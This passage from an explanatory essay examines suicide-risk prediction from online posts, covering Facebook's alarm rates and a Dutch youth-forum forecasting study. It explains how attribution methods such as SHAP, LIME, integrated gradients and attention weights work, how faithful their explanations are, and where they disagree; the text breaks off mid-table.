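Accuracy is a misleading measure of this model. It classifies 989,991 of the million posts correctly, so a company could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 per cent accurate and would help nobody. Facebook would therefore have to publish precision and recall, separately for the software and for the decision to call the police.

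Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. If a stricter setting caught 60 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 1,060 alarms, of which nearly 6 per cent would be correct. But the model would miss 40 people instead of 10. Facebook's engineers wrote that they ran a mix of classifiers to maximise recall, which leaves reviewers with more false alarms to filter out.

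### What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewing the 10,089 alarms at two minutes per post would take 336 hours. If the reviewers recognised 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly passed on 1 per cent of the false ones, they would refer to the police 81 people who were in danger and about 100 who were not. More than half of the police visits would still be unnecessary.

Even this assumes that reviewers do not tend to make the same mistakes as the model. If they see only the text that misled the software, it may mislead them too. They need information that the model did not have or could not use properly, such as whether the words are a quotation or a joke, how the person normally writes, and whether friends' comments suggest they know something. Dan Reidenberg, who helped Facebook launch the programme, told Business Insider that he had encouraged the company to look at people's profiles for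 this reason. Hiding the writer's name at the first stage protects privacy but removes some of that context.

The Ringer (2017) describes a Toronto woman whom police visited for two hours in a New York hotel because an acquaintance had reported song lyrics she had posted. She was not in danger that day. The next winter she posted about suicidal thoughts and a friend reported it, but Facebook did not intervene. Both reports came from people, not software. A reviewer who recognised the lyrics might have prevented the visit, although the woman's suicide attempt years before wrongly suggested that she was in danger.

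The reviewer also needs to know what made the score high. If removing one ambiguous phrase would bring the post below the threshold, the reviewer can concentrate on that phrase. If the text is mild and the score depends largely on the time of posting, the reviewer has much less reason to call anyone. Rosen reports that reviewers of live video can see when comments, reactions and reports increase, which at least directs them to the relevant evidence. A score of 0.9 alone doesn't show them where to look, and Marks warns that it may nudge them towards calling the police despite their doubts. They could resist this more easily if they knew how many earlier alarms with that score were false.

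### When help hides the answer

False alarms are hard to identify even with complete records. Suppose a reviewer calls the police, officers reach the person, and no suicide follows. The person may never have been in danger, or the visit may have saved them. The record is the same in either case, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the visit.

This can make a good programme look useless. If all 90 people whom the model correctly flagged would have attempted suicide without help, and help prevents 80 of these attempts, the record contains ten attempts among the 10,089 alarms. It would contain 90 if help had achieved nothing. An analyst who counted only alarms followed by an attempt as correct would therefore rate the model lower when the help worked better. Engineers who used the same record as training labels would train the model to ignore the kinds of post for which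 help had been most effective.

Facebook's spokeswoman told Marks that the company mostly did not know how welfare checks ended, because emergency workers usually keep this confidential. Marks is right to ask for outcomes, which would reveal injuries, arrests and forced hospital stays. They could also reveal missed cases, if the company learned of suicides by people it had not flagged. But they could not show whether a particular alert had been necessary.

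Comparing groups can show whether a programme helps on average. Researchers could compare people whose posts scored just above the threshold for review with people whose posts scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar apart from the review. Researchers would need access to health records and would have to protect them strictly. The American Department of Veterans Affairs, which forecasts suicide risk from medical records and offers appointments to veterans at high risk, has compared participants with non-participants. The New York Times reported preliminary findings of fewer deaths among participants, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

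A stated reason can reveal that the model has misread a joke or a song lyric while there is still time to cancel the call, and it gives the affected person something specific to dispute afterwards. By comparing the reasons for many alerts, an auditor can also find that the model keeps misreading one group's slang. But a faithful reason explains only why a post scored high. For Facebook's model, that means why the post resembled others that earlier reviewers had taken seriously. In the Ohio case, the woman had written that she intended to end her life, so the reason for the alert was plain. She denied it when the officer found her, and neither her post nor any explanation of its score could show him whether she was still in danger.

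## Which messages drove a prediction: a study of adolescents at risk

When a model flags a person who has not yet mentioned suicide, the reason is much harder to see than it was in the Ohio case. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) built a model that uses a user's earlier messages on a Dutch youth forum to forecast whether that user will later write about having suicidal thoughts. They used the attribution method SHAP to find out which messages had influenced a forecast.

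### The forum and the forecasts

The forum belongs to De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch help service for young people. Adolescents aged 12 to 18 write on it anonymously about topics such as feelings, relationships and sexuality. The researchers collected more than 37,000 posts and the replies to them, with the service's permission and the approval of a university ethics committee.

Blum and colleagues first had to find the posts in which users reported suicidal thoughts, plans or actions of their own. Two annotators followed the guidelines of a clinical questionnaire to label 100 posts that users had tagged with words for suicide, and settled their disagreements. One of them then labelled the rest of the tagged posts. This gave 569 reports and 138 other posts that mentioned suicide, for example because the writer was worried about someone else. The researchers added 1,300 posts from the rest of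 the forum and trained a language model on all of these posts to detect reports. In tests, the model found 91 per cent of the reports, and 92 per cent of the posts it picked out were reports.

They then ran the detector on the whole forum. It identified 284 users who had written at least one report after earlier messages, and 7,256 who had written none. For the 284, the forecasting model received only messages written before the report, so its forecast could not rely on the report itself.

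The forecasting model has about 222 million weights. One part converts each post or reply into a vector, and another processes up to 30 of these vectors in order. A third part processes the titles and tags of the threads the user has written in. The last layer combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

The model flagged 71 per cent of the users who went on to write a report and 26 per cent of those who did not. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it classified correctly in the two groups, was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was only 0.10, because far more users wrote no report than wrote one. On this forum, those rates mean about 200 correct warnings and 1,900 false ones. Random guessing would have a precision of 0.04, so a warning carries some information, but far too little to justify sending the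 police to a teenager's home.

Some of the false warnings may concern adolescents who were in distress and never wrote about it. On the other hand, a report of suicidal thoughts is not a suicide attempt, and the detector must have put some users in the wrong group. Another limitation is that the test gave the model each user's history right up to the report. For 23 per cent of the users who reported suicidal thoughts, the most influential message came less than a day before the report, which would leave a moderator very little time.

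*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports seemingly much better results on a similar task, with an accuracy of 95.5 per cent on Reddit. The data contained 500 users who later posted in a community about suicidal thoughts and 500 who had never taken part in a mental-health community. These groups are probably easier to tell apart than users of the same help forum, and their equal size obscures the problem of false alarms. If the model classified 95.5 per cent of each group correctly, but only 3.8 per cent of users were in the at-risk group, as in the Dutch data, more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

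### Ten messages and a score of 0.99

To illustrate what a moderator might see, Blum and colleagues made up a user with ten messages and a score of 0.99. SHAP divides the score as follows.

| Message | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Post about being overwhelmed by school | +0.26 |
| Reply to someone seeking advice against self-harm | +0.22 |
| Reply in a thread about how to study | +0.08 |
| Reply in a thread about using a phone at night | +0.08 |
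| Six other messages together | −0.15 |

With this list, a moderator could read the two most influential messages first. The researchers suggest this use but warn that adolescents choose the forum because it is anonymous. Adolescents might stop posting if they knew that software was assessing their messages and that someone might contact them.

The contributions add up to 0.49, so the score of 0.99 starts from a baseline of 0.50. This may reflect the training data, in which the researchers made the two groups equal in size because that worked best. Because of this balancing, 0.99 is not a 99 per cent probability. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities for the balanced data, fitting them to the forum would mean multiplying the odds of 99 to 1 by 284/7,256, which gives about 3.9 to 1, or a probability of 79 per cent. A moderator could not learn this from the list of contributions, which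 shows how the messages produced the score but not what probability the score corresponds to.

### Dividing the score among three messages

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a forecast, the players are the messages, a coalition is any set of messages the model reads, and the coalition's worth is the resulting score.

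In an invented example, a user has three messages, A, B and C. The model's score is 0.10 with no messages, 0.20 with only A, 0.40 with only B and 0.15 with only C. It is 0.70 with A and B, 0.25 with A and C, 0.45 with B and C, and 0.75 with all three. The task is to divide the rise of 0.65, from 0.10 to 0.75, among the messages.

Shapley's method adds the messages one at a time and credits each with the increase it causes in the score. Because this credit depends on the order, the method averages it over all possible orders. For example, message A raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes after B.

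| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average | **0.20** | **0.40** | **0.05** |

The averages add up to 0.65, as they must, since the increases in every row do. For n messages, the general formula is

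φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where φ_i is the Shapley value of message i, v is the model's score, and S runs over every set of messages that leaves out i. The number of messages in S is |S|. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the messages in S come before i. For A, the formula gives 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.20.

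These numbers don't show the joint effect of A and B. A alone raises the score by 0.10 and B alone by 0.30, but together they raise it by 0.60. The extra 0.20 appears only when the model reads both, and the averaging assigns half of it to each. A's value of 0.20 therefore includes 0.10 that depends on B, but a moderator could not tell this from the list.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and gave a reason for choosing this average. They considered explanations that assign one number to each part of the input and add these numbers up. They required the sum to match the model's score and missing parts to get zero. They also required that a part's number not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Their theorem shows that, among explanations that are simple sums, only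 Shapley values meet all three conditions.

A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that removing that part of the input would lower the score. In an example from their experiments, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. Yet curing the cough would raise the score to 5. A moderator who needs to know what would happen without a message should therefore run the model without it.

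Lundberg and Lee also asked people who knew the rules of such small examples to divide the credit, and these answers agreed with SHAP much more than with rival methods. This supports SHAP as a way to divide credit when people can see the rule, which they can't in a network with 222 million weights.

### How evenly the messages share the influence

Blum and colleagues used the SHAP values to find out whether the model typically relied on one message or on many. Their measure is normalised entropy. If p_i is message i's share of the total influence, with plus and minus signs ignored, it is

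H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_n log p_n) / log n

H is 0 if one message has all the influence and 1 if all messages have equal influence. Among users with more than one message, H averaged 0.90. The researchers concluded that forecasts usually depend on a diverse set of messages and that this shows how difficult the task is.

The measure H is less informative than it looks, because it stays high even when the influence is quite uneven. In the three-message example, H is still 0.78 although B has 62 per cent of the influence. H is also about 0.78 for the made-up user with the score of 0.99, although two of the ten messages have 61 per cent of the influence. For a user whose two messages have 68 and 32 per cent of the influence, H is 0.90. Such short histories are common on the forum, where half of the users had written three messages or fewer.

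The average shows that the model does not usually react to a single message and ignore the rest. It is little evidence of how difficult the task is, since another model might reach the same accuracy by relying on fewer messages. A moderator who reads only the one or two messages at the top of the list may miss much of what produced the score.

### Why SHAP has to approximate

An exact calculation needs the model's score for every possible set of messages, and each additional message doubles the number of sets. Three messages form 8 sets and ten form 1,024. The Dutch model can process up to 30 messages, which form about 1.07 billion sets. At a thousand runs per second, the calculation for one user would take more than 12 days.

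Three quarters of the forum's users had written eight messages or fewer, so exact values would have taken at most 256 runs per user. Approximation is unavoidable for the most active users. It is also unavoidable for attributions to single words, because a post of 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible sets of words.

Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on only a sample of the sets. It then looks for the sum of separate contributions that best fits the resulting scores. In this fit, a set with k of the n messages has the weight

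(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k messages. For a user with ten messages, a set containing one message counts 70 times as much as a set containing five. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the complete one, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends. With every set included, the result is the Shapley values. With a sample, it is an estimate that can change from one run to the next.

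Researchers are still improving the sampling. *Adalina* (2026) gives a number of runs that is enough for some versions of Kernel SHAP. This number grows roughly as n log n, far more slowly than 2ⁿ, but it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of inputs, so the fit can represent joint effects like the one between A and B.

### LIME and the missing 0.05

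LIME, the method that picked out influential words in the 2026 system for forecasting share prices from news, also fits a simple sum to the model's scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how it works. The program splits the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words or messages. It makes many copies, removes a random selection of parts from each, and runs the model on all of them. Copies further from the original get less weight, usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ determines how quickly the weight falls. The program then finds the weighted sum of a limited number of parts that comes closest to the model's scores, counting errors more on copies closer to the original, and gives the sum's coefficients as the explanation.

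With three messages, there is no need for random samples, because the program can try all eight sets. If they all have equal weight, the best-fitting formula is

score ≈ 0.05 + 0.20A + 0.40B + 0.05C

where each letter is 1 if the message is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients are the same as the Shapley values. This is because the only joint effect in the example involves two messages; if an effect needed three, they would usually differ. But the starting value is 0.05, whereas the model's real score without messages is 0.10.

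| Messages shown | Model | Equal-weight fit | SHAP sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

For the complete history, the formula predicts 0.70 and the model predicts 0.75. The gap arises because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent an effect that needs both A and B, so the fit spreads the error evenly over all eight cases. It is not a sampling error, since the fit used every case. The gap can matter in practice, because if the alarm threshold were 0.72, the model would flag this user but the formula offered as its explanation would not.

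SHAP's sum matches the model's score exactly for the empty and the complete history, but the same joint effect makes the sum wrong by 0.10 in four of the other cases. So even when an explanation adds up exactly to the score a moderator sees, it may not describe how the model treats the messages.

The weights also affect LIME's coefficients. If σ were so small that only the complete history and the copies with one message removed counted, each coefficient would equal the drop in the score when that message is removed: 0.30 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.05 for C. These add up to 0.85, more than the whole score, because A and B each get full credit for their joint effect. Neither set is wrong, but an operator who reports one should state how the program weighted the copies.

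With longer inputs, LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME, including the random choice of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing users the result, which would at least reveal a very poor fit.

Even an imperfect explanation can uncover a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. The program would have been less accurate on messages without those headers.

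### Integrated gradients

SHAP and LIME usually treat the model as a closed box and observe how its scores change as its input changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents integrated gradients, a method that instead uses gradients from the network's own calculations. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly.

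The gradient at the actual input can be misleading when the score has levelled off. The formula that turns the last layer's sum into a score, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has a slope of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. The messages that raised a user's score to 0.99 could therefore appear to have almost no influence.

To avoid this, integrated gradients starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It adds up the gradients along the way:

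IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline.

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, so F(x, y) = xy. The baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 1). Along the straight line between them, both inputs equal α. The gradient for x is y, which equals α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so x gets 0.5. By symmetry, y also gets 0.5, and together they account for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

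A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With 20 steps, each input in this example gets 0.525, so the total is 5 per cent too high. With 300 steps, each gets 0.502. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were generally enough to come within 5 per cent, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend comparing the total with the actual difference in scores and adding steps if the two don't match.

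In a text model, the inputs to this calculation are the numbers in the word vectors. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its numbers, and a message's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its words. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a program that classified questions, they found that the name "Charles" pushed the program towards expecting a yes-or-no answer, because of an accident of the training data.

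They also argued that the straight line is the natural choice because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. As with SHAP, how persuasive such a proof is depends on how persuasive its conditions are.

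### Access, cost and the choice of baseline

| | Kernel SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Scores for altered inputs | Scores for altered inputs | Gradients inside the network |
| Typical cost | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling | Thousands of runs | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Stand-in for a missing part | Values from other data, or a fixed substitute | Removal of the part | A baseline, for text often all zeros |
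| Total of the attributions | Rise from the baseline score | Need not match the score | Rise from the baseline score, apart from rounding |

Integrated gradients usually requires the model's weights, which owners are less likely to share than its scores. But it needs little computation for long inputs, because the number of steps does not depend directly on the number of words. LIME's running time depends mostly on the model. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, 5,000 runs of a large random forest took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

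The methods can give different attributions for the same forecast, and so can a single method with different baselines. Suppose message B in the three-message example is a month old and a moderator wants to know what has changed since. The natural baseline is then the score with B alone, 0.40. A accounts for 0.30 of the rise to 0.75 and C for 0.05, whereas A's attribution was only 0.20 when the baseline was an empty history. Because the baseline depends on the question, an attribution needs to be reported with its baseline.

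*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called the choice of baseline an open research question. The choice is especially awkward for text. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for every word, because unimportant words tend to get small vectors in training, but no real text corresponds to this baseline. Lundberg and Lee define the score without a message as the expected score given the remaining messages. Calculating this properly would require knowing what else a user with those messages might have written. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and fills the gap from other data, which could put a cheerful holiday post into a history of growing despair. The model may not have been trained on anything similar, so its score for such a mixture may reveal little about how it scores real users.

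Removing whole messages is less artificial on the Dutch forum, because many real users have written only one or two. But the model processes messages in order, so removing one also makes its neighbours adjacent, and the shorter history may itself affect the score.

### Influence on the score and causes of distress

An attribution of +0.26 next to a post about school means that the post raised the model's score. Even if the attribution is perfectly faithful, a moderator can't conclude from it that school is making the adolescent suicidal. If bullied adolescents often write that school is too much for them, the model can learn to raise its score for such posts without any information about bullying. Changing the adolescent's timetable would then not help, and deleting the post would lower the score without changing anything in the adolescent's life.

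The forecast also concerns what a user will write, so a post about school may raise the score because people who talk openly about one problem are more likely to talk about others. An equally distressed adolescent who says little would get a lower score. Similarly, a message with a negative attribution does not necessarily indicate something that protects its writer.

The SHAP documentation includes a warning about this mistake. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues write that it is tempting to assume such tools can identify what decision-makers should change to get a different outcome. To find out whether reducing pressure at school prevents suicidal thoughts, researchers would have to compare adolescents whose school reduced it with similar adolescents whose school did not. More accurate attributions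 could not replace that comparison. Blum and colleagues add that a sudden event outside the forum may lead to suicidal thoughts, and an event the adolescent has never written about cannot receive an attribution.

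## Experiments that check attributions against the model

People cannot tell by reading an attribution whether it is faithful. Since 2018, researchers have published experiments that test this by altering a network or its input in a known way and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. Some popular methods did badly in these experiments.

### Scrambling the weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers makes its output meaningless, so a faithful explanation of that output should look quite different from before. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test attribution methods on image classifiers. These methods score every pixel and display the scores as a picture called a saliency map. The researchers randomised one layer after another, starting at the output end, and compared each new map with the original.

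The simplest method, which shows the gradient for each pixel, passed the test because its maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, so they could not help an engineer find a fault in the weights. The maps still looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector produces very similar pictures without training or a model.

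In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

The results for integrated gradients were mixed. When the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps ranked the pixels much as they had before randomisation, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Shapes stay visible partly because the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. For a white digit on a black background,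 with black as the baseline, that difference is zero for every background pixel, so the background gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, and the digit stands out.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test text, where the equivalent fault would be a method that highlights "murder" in the post about the pizza regardless of what the network has learned. Most readers would accept this explanation because they would have picked the same word.

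*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the researchers used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure in the original test is therefore less conclusive than it seemed in 2018. Passing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, because the explanation can change with the weights and still describe them wrongly. Researchers still use the test as one check among several. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image network barely changed how one method ranked the pixels, although one of the three similarity measures showed a change.

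### Moving the attention

Many language models contain something that looks like a ready-made explanation. An attention layer gives each position in the text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The rest of the network then works with the weighted average

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

where h_t is the list of numbers the network has computed for position t, and α_t is the attention weight of that position. Researchers often coloured the words of a text according to these weights and presented the result as the reason for the output.

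In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In one of their datasets, the task was to recognise tweets that mention harmful drug reactions. They first compared the attention weights with gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two lists put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if the lists are unrelated. For the tweets, τ averaged 0.45. If there are no ties, the two lists agreed on nearly three quarters of the pairs, compared with half by chance. For messages about baseball and hockey, τ was about 0.1.

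They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The model gave one film review a score of 0.01, meaning it was almost certainly negative, and the largest attention weight was on "waste". With the new weights, most of the attention was on "was", and the score was still 0.01. Anyone who saw only the new weights would have concluded that "was" made the review negative.

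The network's design probably explains much of this. It read each text in both directions, so the numbers at each position also contained information about the surrounding words. A weight on the position of "was" is therefore partly a weight on the words around it. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed every word separately, τ for the tweets rose to 0.71. Attention was also more informative for hospital notes about patients with diabetes, in which a few words are decisive. Moving attention away from those words changed the output considerably.

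Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the altered weights. The part of the network that computes attention weights is trained jointly with the rest. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. It was unsurprising that they found alternatives, since film reviews averaged 179 words and the new weights had to match only one score per review.

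Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. When attention affects a network's performance this little, changing the attention weights can't show much about whether attention explains the network's predictions. For the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention contributed something there.

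They then trained a complete second network to reproduce the first one's scores while placing its attention weights on different words. This worked for film reviews. The second network had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although their attention weights differed by an average of 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they used both in a simple model that processed each word without its context. The table shows that model's F1.

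| Source of the attention weights | Film reviews | Diabetes notes |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to attend to other words | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original attention weights evidently contain more information about which words matter than the alternatives do, though on a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the two did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. But they concede that networks with nearly identical scores can have very different attention weights, and that this should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious. This concession matters more than their defence of attention to a person who wants to contest a score. *The elephant in the interpretability room*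 (2020) concludes from the debate that researchers who want to know which words influenced an output should use methods designed for that purpose, such as integrated gradients.

The reply did not cover the tweets, because some of them were no longer available.

### How often the methods disagree

Methods designed to attribute a prediction to its input features often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. They expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs, but not on the exact numbers, since the methods calculate different things. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether a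 bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For text, they used a network that sorted news items by topic with 91 per cent accuracy, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average item. Their strictest measures of order count the positions where both methods list the same word. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one position in ten matched. Two random rankings of 44 words would match in about one position in 44, so the lists were related. Even so, a person reading them from the top would get very different accounts of the network's decision.

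The lists were more alike when order was ignored. One pair of gradient methods shared 61 per cent of the top words, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Methods also disagreed less on a model with only seven inputs, and LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large regions. Attributing a forecast to whole messages, as Blum and colleagues did for the Dutch forum, may therefore give more consistent results than attributing it to single words.

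Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to see how they chose between them. Participants based about a third of their choices on a method's theory or the age of its paper, and another third on which explanation matched their intuition. They also often said that they simply used LIME or SHAP for this kind of data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86 per cent who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do refers to 12 of these 14 people.

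Practitioners still use the same methods, and many are dissatisfied with them. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts, eight of whom had used SHAP and seven LIME. Only four said their methods achieved what they wanted. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

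### Two correct answers about three messages

Two methods can also disagree and both be right. In another invented example, a user has written three messages. A and B describe sleepless nights, and C is about homework. The model's scores are as follows.

| Messages the model reads | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Only C | 0.15 |
| A, B or both, without C | 0.70 |
| A, B or both, with C | 0.75 |

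One way to explain the score of 0.75 is to delete one message at a time. Deleting only A or only B leaves the score at 0.75, because the other message is enough to keep it high. Deleting only C lowers the score to 0.70. The deletion method therefore attributes 0 to A, 0 to B and 0.05 to C.

The Shapley values, which average each message's contribution over all orders of the messages, are different. A adds 0.60 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after. It comes before B in half of the orders, so its value is 0.30. B's value is also 0.30, for the same reason. C always adds 0.05, so its value is 0.05.

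| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one message | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The deletion method measures how the score would change if a single message were missing. If a moderator learned that A was only a song lyric, removing it would leave the score the same, and the attribution of 0 correctly reflects that. The Shapley value divides the rise from 0.10 to 0.75 among the messages. It is more useful to a moderator who wants to know what the forecast is based on, because the deletion list would direct that moderator to the homework message.

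Neither list shows that A and B can substitute for each other. To discover this, someone has to delete both, which lowers the score to 0.15. A flip set, like the one in the system for forecasting share prices from news, can include several messages, so it would contain both A and B if the alarm threshold were 0.5.

Real messages are rarely exact substitutes, so a method will usually rank one above the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that such a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally good models use nearly the same information, but one relies more on message A and the other more on message B. If the ranking is faithful to each model, it changes when the company switches models. If it stays the same, it is unfaithful to one of them, and if it leaves A and B tied, it is incomplete. The message the moderator sees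 first may therefore depend on which model the company happened to train.

### Disagreement among the tests of faithfulness

Ideally, a test of faithfulness would decide between the two lists. One common test removes the part that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. Another keeps only that part and measures how much of the score remains. The deletion list ranks C first. The Shapley list has A and B tied at the top, so suppose we break the tie by putting A first.

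Removing C lowers the score by 0.05, while removing A does not lower it, so the deletion list does better on the first test. Keeping only C leaves a score of 0.15, while keeping only A leaves 0.70, so the Shapley list does better on the second. The Shapley list also does better on the first test when it removes the top two messages instead of one. Removing A and B, the top two on the Shapley list, lowers the score by 0.60, while removing the deletion list's top two, C and one of the others, lowers it by only 0.05.

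*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes reversals of this kind among established measures as a practical problem for developers and auditors. A company that reports only one measure could choose the one on which its preferred method does best. Checking that the attributions add up to the score does not help, because methods built to add up pass automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

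The tests can still identify weak methods. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), LIME and two methods based on Shapley values did better on 100 texts than a method that deletes one word at a time, whether the researchers removed the top words or kept only those. This would be expected if texts often contain several words that can replace one another. The results also depended on how words were removed. In one task, replacing them with a placeholder reduced the measured effect for Kernel SHAP from 0.658 to 0.584.

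A more direct check is to change one part of the model's calculation and see whether the attribution predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a check for 116 features inside a language model. The correlation between SHAP's attributions and the actual effects was 0.26 for size and about zero for direction. SHAP therefore gave some indication of which features mattered, but almost none of whether they raised or lowered the output. People affected by a forecast need the direction to know what counted against them.

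### What a sum of attributions cannot reveal

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, meaning their attributions add up to the change from the baseline score. They are also linear, so if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods with both properties can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

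An invented model with one input, the share of a user's messages written at night, shows how this can happen. The baseline is 0, and this user's share is 0.5. Two versions of the model both score the baseline at 0.20 and the user at 0.60.

| Share of messages written at night | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
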